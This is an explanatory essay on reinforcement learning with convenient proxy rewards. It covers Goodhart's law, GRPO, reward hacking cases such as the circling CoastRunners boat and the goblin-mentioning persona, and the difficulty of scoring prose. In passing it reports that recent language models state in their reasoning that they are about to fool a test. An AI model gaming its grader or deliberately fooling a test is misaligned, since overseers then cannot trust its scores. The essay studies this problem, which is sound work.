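# Reinforcement learning on convenient evaluations: what happens when an organisation cannot state the quality it wants

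## Rewards, graders and Goodhart's law

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by scoring its outputs and making high-scoring behaviour more frequent. Developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, use it after first training the model to predict text. Every output needs a score. In chess, the score can be based on who won, which the rules determine. For a legal summary or a reply to someone in distress, the organisation training the model often cannot fully state what makes one output better than another, but it still has to score them. It often uses the score that is easiest to compute, and training then raises that score whether or not the outputs get better.

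*Intended quality* is what the organisation wants from an output, whether or not anyone has written it down. A *proxy* is a measurable score that stands in for it. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, Rogero (2026) gives the examples of user ratings standing in for helpful conversation, and passing unit tests (small programs that check whether a piece of code does what it should) standing in for working code. A *convenient evaluation* is one that somebody chose mainly because it is cheap, fast or easy to agree on. The *grader* is whatever assigns the score, which may be a person, a test suite or a second model.

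### One training step

Group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, makes the procedure easy to follow. Researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) and later used it to train R1-Zero and R1, two models that write out long reasoning before they answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives the settings needed to describe a single step with real figures.

The step begins with 32 questions. The model in training, which researchers call the *policy* because it amounts to a set of probabilities over possible outputs, writes 16 answers to each. The answers differ because the model picks each word partly at random. The grader scores all 512 answers. For a mathematics problem, the grader is a short program that compares the final answer with the known solution. The model has to put its final answer in a fixed place, such as a box. For competition programming, the grader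 runs the code against a set of test cases. R1-Zero also earned a reward for keeping its reasoning inside designated tags.

The algorithm then compares the answers within each group of 16. Suppose that 4 answers to a question are right and score 1, while the other 12 score 0 (leaving the formatting reward aside). The group's average is 0.25. The algorithm subtracts that average from every score and divides by the standard deviation, about 0.43, so each right answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. The result is the answer's *advantage*, which the textbook by Lambert (2025), *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains as how much better an action is than the average. The algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make answers with a positive advantage more probable and the rest less probable, with a limit on how much any one update can gain by shifting those probabilities.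 The next step starts from the adjusted policy.

The algorithm learns by comparing answers within a group. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out that it therefore has nothing to learn from when all the answers in a group succeed or all fail. It also cannot learn from differences that the grader does not register. If a brilliant proof and a barely adequate one both score 1, that pair does not train the model to prefer the brilliant one. *FIPO* (2026) notes that GRPO also gives every token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer the same advantage, whatever that token contributed. If an answer contains a mistake but still reaches the right number, the mistake is reinforced along with the rest.

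Graders accept some bad outputs (*false positives*) and reject some good ones (*false negatives*). If one of the four passing programs in the group above breaks on inputs the tests don't cover, it still receives +1.73, the same as the three sound programs. A correct solution that the grader rejected would receive −0.58, the same as the real failures. The algorithm has no other information with which to correct either mistake.

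### When no program can check the answer

Test cases and boxed answers cover only part of what a developer wants from a chatbot. For general questions, DeepSeek's team trained a *reward model*, a neural network that predicts how well people would like a reply. They generated its training data by having an earlier language model, DeepSeek-V3, compare pairs of replies four times each, in shuffled order, and kept 66,000 pairs with a clear preference. The reward model therefore learned to predict DeepSeek-V3's estimates of what people would prefer, and the policy was trained on those predictions.

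The team did not fully trust this number. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that they used no neural reward models for the reasoning tasks because they had seen reward hacking (high scores gained in ways the designers did not intend) with such models in large training runs. For the same reason, they used the preference reward in only the final 400 of the 1,700 steps in the last stage of R1's training. This is one laboratory's account of its own practice, but it is significant that the team limited its use of a grader it had built itself.

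Even the rule-based graders used to train R1-Zero did not measure readability. As the model's answers became more accurate, its reasoning began to mix English and Chinese and became hard to read. For R1, the team added a reward for the proportion of words in the target language and accepted a slight loss of performance.

### How far the policy has moved

Developers usually track a training run with the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which measures how far the trained policy's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, usually the model that training started from. To compute it, they sample outputs from the trained policy and average the logarithm of the ratio between each output's probability under the trained policy and its probability under the reference. The divergence is zero if the probabilities have not changed. If the starting model gave a blunt reply half the time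 and a flattering one half the time, and the trained model gives the flattering one 90% of the time, the divergence is about 0.37 using natural logarithms.

GRPO subtracts a multiple of this quantity from what it maximises, so departing from the reference model helps only if it adds more reward than the penalty removes. *DeepSeekMath* describes a penalty of this kind as the standard defence against *overoptimisation*, which is training so long that the intended quality falls while the proxy still rises. How well the penalty works depends on the settings. The multiple was 0.04 in that work and 0.001 for R1-Zero. R1-Zero's developers also replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty limited how fast the model changed more than how far it moved in total.

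### Three routes by which an evaluation exerts pressure

*Hill climbing* is engineers' term for making repeated small changes and keeping the ones that raise a score. The training step above does this automatically. People also do it by hand, so an evaluation can shape a model without ever serving as its reward.

The training reward is still the most direct way for an evaluation's flaws to affect a model. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps with 512 answers per step, or about 5.3 million graded answers. If the grader has a consistent weakness, a run of that size gives the policy many chances to produce an answer that benefits from it.

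An evaluation can also determine which version of a model the developer keeps. A training run saves copies of the model at intervals, called checkpoints, and the developer may run them all on a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions) and keep the one that scores highest. This selection can raise the score even though no weights change in response to the benchmark. If twenty checkpoints are equally good and chance moves each result up or down by about a point, the highest score will be nearly two points too high on average. Chance doesn't favour any particular kind of checkpoint, but a biased benchmark does. If the benchmark happens to favour long answers, the developer will tend to pick a long-winded checkpoint and may well do so again on the next run.

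The last route is the score that decides whether a model is released. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) describe a regulator who cannot observe the real goal and so accepts every state of the world whose metric clears a threshold. A company that releases a model once it reaches a set score is in much the same position. Its staff are under pressure to reach that score, and they change the training data, the instructions or the reward itself until the model passes. They may run the release test only a few dozen times, far fewer than 5.3 million, but each result can redirect the whole project. A separate release test gives some protection against a faulty reward, unless it shares the reward's weakness, in which case it will also give high scores to the wrong behaviour.

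### Goodhart's remark and Strathern's

Central bankers faced a similar problem half a century ago. A Reserve Bank of Australia bibliography lists a paper by the British economist Charles Goodhart, on the United Kingdom's experience of monetary management, from the bank's July 1975 conference in Sydney. Manheim and Garrabrant quote him as saying there that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes".

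The regularity in question linked the quantity of money to incomes, and so to inflation. *Goodhart's law* (2018), an unsigned first-person blog post that appears to reproduce an encyclopedia entry by Goodhart, gives the background. Central banks in the early 1970s wanted a measure of money to guide policy, and each tended to pick the one with the steadiest record. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the measures the banks had picked seemed to do worst. McIntyre (2000) reports one explanation, that financial institutions can easily invent new kinds of asset, which leaves the official count of money measuring the wrong thing. Some of the effect may have been chance, since a series picked for having the best record will probably do somewhat worse afterwards. The post calls Goodhart's remark a humorous throwaway line based on limited observation.

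The shorter and better-known version of the law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who was building on an essay by Keith Hoskin. Strathern (1997), *‘Improving ratings’*, is about the audit of British universities. She observed that the more everyone expects students to reach a certain class of degree, the less an examiner can learn from that degree about any one student.

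Goodhart's statement concerns a correlation between two quantities, and what happens to it when an authority tries to use one of them to control the other. Strathern's concerns any measure of performance, and people who know they are being measured. Hers is also the stronger claim, since she wrote that a measure "ceases" to be good, and Goodhart wrote only that a regularity "will tend to" collapse. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (2023), which Goodhart co-wrote, keeps the 1975 wording when discussing the use of machine learning to score borrowers and predict corporate defaults.

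Goodhart's older, more cautious wording fits reinforcement learning better than Strathern's. People choose a proxy because it tracks the intended quality across ordinary outputs, but training then puts pressure on the proxy alone. Manheim and Garrabrant similarly define a Goodhart effect as a collapse, caused by optimisation, of the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy. Strathern's sentence, read literally, is too strong because it would rule out all training on a score. R1-Zero was trained only on rule-checked answers, and its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Neither wording specifies the threshold at which the collapse begins, and formal results on that point require further assumptions.

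### The boat that did not race

The standard example of a proxy diverging from its goal comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game described in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei. Most people would say that the aim is to finish the course quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But the game awards points for hitting targets along the way, not for progress around the course. OpenAI trained an agent to maximise the score, assuming that a high score would mean good racing.

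The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could keep turning in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each pass to hit them just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. Its score was still on average 20 percent higher than that of human players, and higher than a boat could get by completing the course normally.

The scoring counter worked as the game's makers had programmed it to. Because of the same assumption, the team had also included the game in an internal benchmark for comparing agents on racing games, where the score would have ranked this boat above one that raced properly. Two of the three routes therefore relied on the same faulty score. To see the fault, someone had to watch the boat, or at least check whether it ever finished.

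DeepMind (2020) interprets the episode as a failure of *reward shaping*, the practice of rewarding an agent for progress along the way because the final goal is too distant to learn from directly. These extra rewards can change which strategy is best unless they have a particular mathematical form, roughly one in which an agent that returns to its starting point earns nothing extra. The targets in the lagoon did not have this form, because they rewarded the agent on every lap. Clark and Amodei suggested having agents learn from human demonstrations instead, and guessed that a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the circling.

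The boat is limited evidence about present-day models, because it found the lagoon by trial and error, whereas Rogero describes recent language models that write in their reasoning that they are about to fool a test. Rogero also retells a case from 2026 that is closer to the boat. OpenAI had built a reward model to encourage a "Nerdy" persona, and replies that mentioned goblins and similar creatures happened to score higher. Models trained on that reward learned to mention goblins, and the habit spread when the developers trained new models on those models' outputs.

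### What reward hacking is not

The circling boat was *reward hacking*, which some researchers call *specification gaming*. Its behaviour scored well without being what its designers wanted, so further training entrenches it. Steering into a wall and scoring nothing would be an ordinary error, bad by both the score and the intended quality, and training would tend to remove it. The term applies even when the agent doesn't know what its designers wanted, as with this boat, which had no notion of a race.

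Overfitting is easy to confuse with overoptimisation. An overfitted model has memorised its training examples, so it does well on those and badly on new ones. Lambert distinguishes the two by what the scores being compared measure. In overfitting, both scores measure the same task on different data, whereas an overoptimised model has truly improved at the proxy, which was never quite the right thing to measure. Testing on new questions with the same grader will therefore expose overfitting but usually miss reward hacking, because a style of answer that wins undeserved marks on the old questions will also win them on the new ones. Catching reward hacking takes a different grader or a person reading the answers.

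Some cases are hard to classify as either reward hacking or overfitting. Zech and colleagues found that models trained to detect pneumonia in chest scans had learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, since some hospitals had more pneumonia than others. Rogero counts this as reward hacking, but the models did much worse on unfamiliar scans, which looks more like overfitting by Lambert's test. If the researchers had tested only on new patients from the same hospitals, though, the scores would have stayed high because recognising the hospital would still have helped.

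## Why quality goes unstated and an easy measure replaces it

An organisation's best readers may catch what a score misses, but they often can't say what they look for, so the organisation has no stated standard to reward. They may recognise good work without knowing how they do it, form their standards only as they read, or disagree with each other.

### Knowing more than one can tell

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi gave the best-known account of unstated skill in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), starting from the observation that "we can know more than we can tell". Most people can pick a familiar face out of a thousand others, but they cannot explain how. Polanyi called this *tacit knowledge*. He added that the police could draw out some of it by showing witnesses pictures of noses, mouths and other features and letting them pick the ones that matched, though the witnesses still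 could not say how they matched them.

Chatbot developers use a similar method when they ask raters which of two replies is better. Raters don't have to explain their choices, so the training data captures some of their tacit knowledge but not their reasons. If raters preferred better-argued replies, and those replies were also longer, the choices alone don't show whether argument or length mattered to them. A reward model trained on those choices may learn to score replies by either property.

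Written rules help less than one might expect. Polanyi's *Personal Knowledge* (1958) describes maxims as rules that people can apply correctly only if they already have a practical grasp of the art. "Cut every unnecessary word" is useful advice to an editor who can tell which words are unnecessary. So an organisation can write a long, sensible style guide and still not state its standard in a form that a grader without taste could apply.

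### Criteria that form during grading

Polanyi's witness has a definite face in mind, but people who judge the outputs of language models may not have anything so definite. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) found this in *Who Validates the Validators?*, when they tested EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria, writes several automatic checks for each one, and keeps the checks that best match the user's own thumbs-up and thumbs-down grades. Nine practitioners who had built products with language models used it for up to 40 minutes while thinking aloud. Their task was to produce a set of checks for a system that picked up to three well-known people or things out of a tweet and described each in a sentence.

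The participants needed criteria to grade outputs, but they worked out those criteria by grading. The researchers call this *criteria drift*. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw a kind of bad output they had not thought of, and the same five also reinterpreted existing criteria. Two of them at first failed any answer that listed something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more answers they wanted to require only that most items be proper nouns. One participant twice gave a bad grade to an output they did not think was bad, to be consistent with earlier grades.

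All the participants wanted a rule against hashtags, but if a tweet contained #Nike, one wanted the system to leave Nike out altogether, while another accepted Nike without the symbol. EvalGen gave both people the same check, code that looks for the # character, which matched the second person's grades but not the first's. Further grading could not help the first person, because all the candidate checks were based on the same misreading.

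Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria would settle with more time, because participants were adapting them to the behaviour of the particular model they were evaluating. The study cannot establish this with nine people working for under an hour. The researchers also supplied the task, and someone whose business depended on those tweets might have started with firmer views. It is easier to believe that criteria drift, and the paper cites research showing that teachers often revise a marking scheme as they see more students' mistakes.

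If people's criteria do depend on the outputs they have seen, reinforcement learning adds a problem, because it changes the outputs. A standard that people wrote after reading the starting model's answers will cover that model's faults, but the trained model may have different ones.

### When the judges disagree

In 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published a sample from a model that he said was good at creative writing, and readers disagreed about its quality. Liu (2025), in *when llms can write fiction, how will we know?*, argues that readers share no hidden rubric, because they want different and often incompatible things from fiction. A public vote wouldn't settle the matter either. Liu, for example, found the sample hard to judge because it was metafiction, or fiction about fiction, which he had rarely read and generally disliked. Experts know more but may have a stake in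 the answer, since people who work on language models may want them to write well and many writers would rather they didn't.

Interviewing more experts will not remove a disagreement about taste. Somebody has to decide whose taste counts, and averaging the ratings is one way of deciding. Suppose half the readers give a strange story 10 and the other half give it 2, while everyone gives a pleasant story 7. The strange story averages 6 and the pleasant one 7, so training on the average favours the pleasant story, although half the readers prefer the strange one.

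### What makes a measure convenient

Even if an organisation decides whose judgement it wants, buying that judgement directly may be too expensive and slow for training. For *Art or Artifice?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues (2023) paid creative-writing teachers, literary agents and trained writers $80 each to assess four short stories, or $20 a story. The work took 2 to 2.5 hours. The training run for R1-Zero involved about 5.3 million graded answers, so grading them at this rate would have cost more than $100 million and taken roughly 1,500 working years. Each training step would have had to wait for nearly 300 hours of reading. A program can compare a boxed number with the right answer immediately and at almost no cost.

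Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, explains why such differences matter so much. Some tasks are far easier to check than to do. A sudoku takes a long time to solve, but anyone can check a finished one quickly. With other tasks the checking is harder, and Wei's examples include an essay, which can take longer to fact-check than to write. His "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He lists five properties that help:

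1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes seconds.
3. Many solutions can go through the check at the same time.
4. The result of the check correlates with the quality of the solution as tightly as possible.
5. The check can rank many solutions to one problem by how good they are.

Only the fourth property, that the check tracks quality, connects the score to what the organisation wants, and it is also the hardest to confirm. The organisation can confirm that a check is fast by timing it. To confirm that the check tracks quality, it needs another measure of quality, and it was looking for a check because it lacked one. An organisation choosing among graders will therefore know a lot about their speed and cost but little about their accuracy.

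Wei supports the law by observing that most AI benchmarks are easy to check and that AI has solved most of them so far. But he says that benchmarks without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. If so, the popular benchmarks are a biased sample, and AI's success on them is weak evidence about tasks that nobody found an easy way to score.

Agreement between raters has a similar attraction. An organisation that pays hundreds of people to grade outputs needs to check their work, and comparing their grades is an obvious way to do it. But people can agree perfectly about something irrelevant, such as the number of words in a story. If the organisation chooses criteria by how well raters agree on them, it will favour those that need little judgement, regardless of how much they matter.

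### Rewarding A while hoping for B

Organisations had this problem with people long before they had it with models. The management scholar Steven Kerr described it in a 1975 article, which he updated in *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995). He writes that most organisms try to find out what earns a reward and then do that, or pretend to, "often to the virtual exclusion of activities not rewarded". In one of his examples, universities hope for good teaching but reward research. The 1975 article names several causes, including a fascination with "objective" criteria, which leads managers to look for simple numerical standards even in work that has none. Another is hypocrisy, where the organisation wanted A all along and only claimed to want B.

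Later writers thought Kerr's readers had learned the wrong lesson from him. *On the folly of hoping for A* (2008) complains that research on accounting and control increasingly treats measurement and pay as enough to get the behaviour an organisation wants, and no longer examines the organisation's other means of influence. *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B* (1994) objects that an organisation cannot supply all the goodness itself, and that supposing it must is demeaning to its members. A teacher may teach well without reward because she cares about her students. A model also starts reinforcement learning with unrewarded habits from earlier training, but nothing protects those habits if they lower its score.

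Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom modelled the problem mathematically in 1991. In their model, a worker divides effort between several tasks, and the employer can measure some of them better than others. Paying more for a measured task makes the worker do more of it. It also means she gives up more pay when she spends time on the other tasks.

A simple case shows how bad this can get. A worker has two tasks, and her employer can measure only one of them. She will gladly work 10 hours and doesn't mind how she divides them. Beyond that, her dislike of working longer equals half the square of the extra hours. The value of the work is the hours she spends on one task multiplied by the hours she spends on the other, so it is worth nothing if she neglects either. On a flat wage she divides her time as the employer asks, 5 hours on each, and the work is worth 25.

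Now the employer adds a bonus of *p* for each measured hour. If she spends *a* hours on the measured task and *b* on the other, her gain on top of the wage is

*pa* − ½(*a* + *b* − 10)².

Moving an hour from the unmeasured task to the measured one leaves the second term unchanged and earns her another *p*. She therefore ends up working 10 + *p* hours, all on the measured task, and the value of the work falls from 25 to zero, however small the bonus is. Holmström and Milgrom showed that in such a case the best contract is a flat wage, even though the employer can measure one of the tasks.

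The result depends on the two tasks competing for the same hours. If practising the measured task also made the worker better at the other, a bonus might improve both. The main question when applying the model to reinforcement learning is therefore whether raising the score competes with improving quality. A language model's answers involve trade-offs even though it doesn't get tired. In a 200-word reply, words used on something the grader counts are not available for anything else. Training on the score does much less harm where the same change raises both the score and the quality, as correct reasoning does in a mathematics problem.

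The flat wage has no exact equivalent in reinforcement learning, because a model learns nothing without a reward. The nearest is the KL penalty, which keeps the model closer to its earlier behaviour. An organisation can also decide not to use reinforcement learning for a quality it cannot measure.

### How people have tried to measure good prose

The journalist Jasmine Sun asked researchers, engineers and data workers why language models write so poorly. In *why LLMs are bad writers but good editors* (2026), she reports that one "Writing Evaluator" at Scale AI, a company that supplies AI developers with graded data, had instructions to count exclamation marks as a measure of tone and to grade fan fiction on its "factuality". This is one worker's account, and it doesn't show how common such instructions are. The number of exclamation marks has very little to do with whether the writing is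 good, but counting them could appeal to a busy manager because it is fast and cheap, and raters can quickly settle any disagreement.

Chakrabarty and colleagues made a much more serious attempt. Eight people with backgrounds in creative writing had 20 minutes to propose measures under four headings borrowed from the Torrance tests, a standard assessment of creative thinking. They then read a story from *The New Yorker* and used it as an example to refine their measures. The researchers sorted the 126 proposals into 14 groups and turned one proposal from each group into a yes-or-no question. One question is whether the ending feels "natural and earned", and another is whether the story works on more than one level of meaning. The researchers still used a convenient measure, word count, to decide which proposal in a group was the best articulated.

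Ten other experts then applied the tests to 48 stories. *The New Yorker* had published 12 of them, and three language models of the time (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3) had written the other 36 from one-sentence summaries of the same plots. Three experts judged each story without being told where it came from. The published stories passed 84.7% of the tests on average, and the models' stories passed between 8.7% and 30%.

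The experts agreed only moderately on individual questions. Their average Fleiss' kappa was 0.41, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If passes and fails were equally common, two experts would give the same answer about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They agreed more closely on how many of the 14 tests a story passed, with a correlation of 0.69.

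| Test | Agreement (kappa) | Pass rate, *New Yorker* stories | Pass rate, models' stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.27 | 91.7% | 22.2–55.6% |
| Balance of scene and summary | 0.27 | 91.7% | 8.3–58.3% |
| Ending | 0.48 | 91.7% | 8.3–33.3% |
| Original theme | 0.66 | 75.0% | 0–19.4% |
| More than one level of meaning | 0.66 | 88.9% | 2.8–11.1% |

Surprisingly, the experts agreed least about coherence, which sounds fairly objective, and most about originality of theme and levels of meaning. An organisation that kept only the criteria with the best agreement would drop coherence first. The experts may have agreed more about originality and meaning partly because nearly all the models' stories failed those tests, which set them clearly apart from the professionals' stories. The difference in quality may also partly explain the correlation of 0.69, since it is easier to agree on a ranking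 when a quarter of the stories are by professionals and the rest are by early chatbots. Reinforcement learning usually compares answers that the same model produced minutes apart, and experts would probably agree less about those.

The researchers also had the three language models apply the tests, and the models' verdicts had almost no correlation with the experts'. Those models are now several generations old, but the result shows that a question an expert can use may be useless to another grader. The 14 tests rely heavily on words such as "earned", "appropriate" and "balanced". Much like Polanyi's maxims, these words help an experienced reader see where to look but leave the judging to her.

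### What an upvote measures

Expert verdicts are too expensive to collect in the quantities that training needs, so *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) uses reader votes instead. On the Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts, people post stories in response to a prompt and readers vote for the ones they like. *LitBench* pairs up stories and treats the one with more votes as the better, which gives 43,827 pairs for training graders and another 2,480 for testing them.

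They had to correct for several things that win votes without making a story better. An early story has more time to collect votes, so they kept only pairs in which the winner was the later one. In 65% of those pairs the winner was the longer story, so they removed pairs until neither winners nor losers tended to be longer. A reward model trained without this step scored the longer story much higher in most cases.

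Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best general-purpose model tested as a judge, picked the story with more votes 73% of the time. The best graders trained for the task did so 78% of the time. Asking a trained grader to reason in writing before choosing lowered that rate to 72%, although written reasoning usually helps with mathematics and code.

The grader did less well on stories from outside Reddit. Fein and colleagues had GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 write new stories, then asked 46 crowd workers to compare the ones the trained grader had ranked best and worst for each prompt. The workers preferred the top-ranked story 56.4% of the time. The researchers take this as support for their grader, and it is slightly better than chance, but the best and worst stories in a large batch should have been the easiest to tell apart. On pairs from Chakrabarty and colleagues' expert-judged collection, the grader was right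 in 68 of 144 cases, or 47%, which is no better than chance. It had learned to predict Reddit readers' votes, which apparently didn't help much in predicting what experts admire. The researchers warn that votes also depend on humour, timing and the author's reputation.

### Hard to state, or just neglected?

Models' prose has lagged behind their mathematics and code, and the usual explanation is that good writing is too subjective to score. Sun came to think that this was the easiest obstacle to overcome. She argues that nobody is forcing AI companies to let "philistines write the rubrics", and the 14 tests show that experts can put their taste into words when asked. She wrote out her own standards for Claude and now rates its comments as highly as those of many human editors she has worked with.

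Sun overstates the evidence when she writes that both experts and model judges reached a high level of consensus in the 2023 experiment. The experts agreed only moderately on each question, and the models' verdicts were almost unrelated to theirs. Her own experience with Claude, a much newer model, is encouraging, but she reads its suggestions and ignores the bad ones. Nobody does that during reinforcement learning, and the model being trained gets no reward for qualities that the written standard leaves out.

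Her other explanation is that good writing is not a business priority, so other training goals get in its way. This would be a mild case of Kerr's hypocrisy, in which a company says it wants fine prose but trains its model to be a dependable office assistant. Lambert disagrees in *I wrote an AI textbook*, a 2026 post on his site Interconnects. He thinks writing is a hard skill for which developers lack good training data, and he doesn't think they have simply ignored it.

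Lambert had expected models to overtake his book before he finished it, but he found that they could write a good sentence and not a good chapter. They muddled the organisation and made conceptual errors when they attempted clever writing. They were excellent at finding typos in a manuscript of 200 to 300 pages. He estimates that AI can save an author 10 to 20% of the effort of a book, and notes that some of the models best known for their writing are already quite old. This is one expert's experience with one kind of book, but it fits the argument about checking. It is easier to verify a typo than to judge whether chapter 4 should come before chapter 3, and checking each sentence separately would not reveal that the chapters were in the wrong order.

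He partly accepts the commercial explanation, because he believes that refining models as tools has moved them further from inspiring prose. OpenAI's experiment with fiction is evidence against that explanation, since it shows that at least one large company has tried. Outsiders cannot tell how much neglect contributes without figures on what the companies spend.

Neglect is a good explanation for the exclamation marks, since a company that cared could easily have found something better. It doesn't explain the results of *LitBench* well. *LitBench* was built with care and sensible precautions, but its grader still could not predict expert opinion. On present evidence, experts can describe quality well enough to separate professional stories from weak imitations. Nobody has yet shown that they can describe it well enough to teach a model the finer differences that training would have to reward,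 though more money would at least allow someone to find out.

### When people adopt the measure as their goal

An organisation may also forget that its proxy is a substitute. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2024) calls the result *value capture*. Someone with rich and subtle values adopts a simplified version of them, usually a number, and begins to live by it. For example, a person who took up walking for her health starts to care about the step count. The same could happen to a team that chose a benchmark as a rough guide to good writing and a year later talks about little else. Nguyen objects that the metric distorts the values it stands for.

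In *Against Proxy Optimization*, a 2026 reply, Neth agrees that something goes wrong in these cases but finds it unclear what. Every proxy leaves something out, yet proxies are still useful when the real thing is too complicated to measure, so Neth asks when pursuing one leads to bad results. In the model he uses, resources are limited and the proxy measures only some of the many features that contribute to the world's value. As the proxy approaches its maximum, the features it omits fall to their lowest possible level, just as the worker's unmeasured hours did.

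Whether that is harmful depends on what those features were worth and on the starting point. In Neth's example, the value of a world is its happiness plus its beauty, and the best achievable total is about 6.6. Maximising happiness alone produces a world with no beauty and a total of 4.25, which is slightly better than starting with 2 of each but much worse than starting with 3 of each. Neth calls the condition that guarantees such a loss *Actual Balance*. It requires that some omitted feature is currently above its minimum, and that any achievable world with that feature at its minimum would be worse than the present one. By this reasoning, a crude measure of prose does the most damage to a model that already writes fairly well.

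These results describe where optimisation ends up, not how quickly it gets there, so a proxy can be helpful for a while. Neth's most practical suggestion is to pursue the best available proxy, stop when things start getting worse, and then look for a better one. This requires only a sense of whether things are improving overall, which people can have without being able to define what they value. Polanyi's witness had the same kind of knowledge, and an organisation that cannot write down its standard may have it too. Value capture is dangerous partly because it can destroy that knowledge. If the staff have come to judge the writing by its score, they will see no reason to stop while the score is rising.

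## How optimisation separates the score from the quality

Every proxy contains some error. Some errors only waste part of the training effort, while others leave the outputs worse than they were before training. The mildest kind is random error unrelated to quality.

### The best of a thousand drafts

Suppose a grader scores 1,000 drafts, and each score is the draft's quality plus a random error. Quality and error are independent, and both follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Their variances add, so the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so on average the winning draft scores about 4.6 but has a quality of only about 2.3.

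Half of the winner's lead is luck. The general formula for normal quality and error appears in work by three OpenAI researchers, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*:

expected quality = average quality + (score − average score) × *V* / (*V* + *E*),

where *V* is the variance of quality and *E* is the variance of the error. With equal variances the fraction is one half. If the error had three times the variance of quality, the fraction would be a quarter, and the winner would score about 6.5 with a quality of 1.6.

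| Drafts | Winner's score | Winner's quality | Quality of the truly best draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

The winner's quality keeps rising as the pool grows, though its score overstates that quality by a growing margin. The top-scoring draft is still the best one to pick. Random error of this kind makes a grader inefficient, but it can't explain why training would ever make outputs worse.

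### Four ways for a metric to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant call this effect *regressional Goodhart* and consider it unavoidable, because any inexact metric will produce it. They distinguish it from three other mechanisms that can do more damage.

*Extremal Goodhart* occurs when selecting on the metric leads to extreme cases where the usual relationship between metric and goal no longer holds. One example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds beyond its design range. *Causal Goodhart* occurs when somebody changes the metric, or something connected to it, in a way that bypasses the goal. For example, a teacher who alters her pupils' grades raises the metric without teaching them anything. *Adversarial Goodhart* requires another party with its own goals. In the usual example, which may not be true, British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras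 to collect it.

These can be hard to tell apart in practice. Gao and colleagues use the length of an answer to illustrate two of them. In the extremal case, longer answers were always better in the data that a reward model learned from, so it may score length highly even beyond the point where more words stop helping. In the causal case, length never helped, and well-informed answers just tended to be longer, so padding an answer raises the score without adding information. A developer who sees answers getting longer during training can't tell from the score which of these is happening. One way to find out would be to lengthen some short answers by hand and ask readers whether they improved.

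In 2022, Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate a grader deliberately, and warned that their results might not hold for models that could. Rogero describes language models that write in their reasoning that they are about to fool a test, which suggests that the warning now applies.

### What the score leaves out

A metric can also fail by omitting something, as in Neth's example of happiness and beauty. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a machine whose objective includes only some of the attributes a person cares about. The person always wants more of each attribute, but resources are limited, and each attribute has a minimum level.

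Suppose a model has five units of effort to divide between *a*, which the grader measures, and *b*, which it does not. The quality of the answer is √*a* + √*b*, so each attribute has diminishing returns. The model starts with most of its effort on *b*, and training rewards only *a*.

| Measured *a* | Unmeasured *b* | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3.00 |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.16 |
| 4 | 1 | 3.00 |
| 5 | 0 | 2.24 |

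The score rises throughout. Quality also rises at first, because the model had been neglecting *a*, but after the halfway point each further unit of effort does more harm to *b* than good to *a*. When *a* reaches 4, quality is back where it started, and full optimisation leaves the answer about a quarter worse than at the start.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the last row is typical. If optimisation settles, every attribute that the proxy omits ends at its floor. If an omitted attribute were still above its floor, the machine could raise the proxy by lowering that attribute slightly and using the freed resource for something the proxy counts, so optimisation would not yet have settled.

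Reaching the floor is not always a disaster, and quality in the constructed example can't fall below 2.24. The researchers' stronger claim, that quality can become arbitrarily low, needs two more conditions. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable, which diminishing returns will usually ensure. Second, at least one omitted attribute must have a sufficiently low floor. "Accuracy" may have a much lower floor than "helpful detail", because an answer that invents its sources can harm a reader, while one that leaves them out is only less useful.

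Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, meaningful engagement, diversity of content and community well-being, but they put only the first two in the objective because those are easier to measure. Overall value rises for a while, levels off and then falls. The researchers found that it eventually became negative whichever two attributes the objective included.

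As in Holmström and Milgrom's model, the loss depends on whether improving what is measured worsens what is not. A weak model may still have easy ways to raise its score without making anything else worse, so a proxy can work well in early experiments and then do harm in a longer training run.

### Which proxies are safe under any optimiser?

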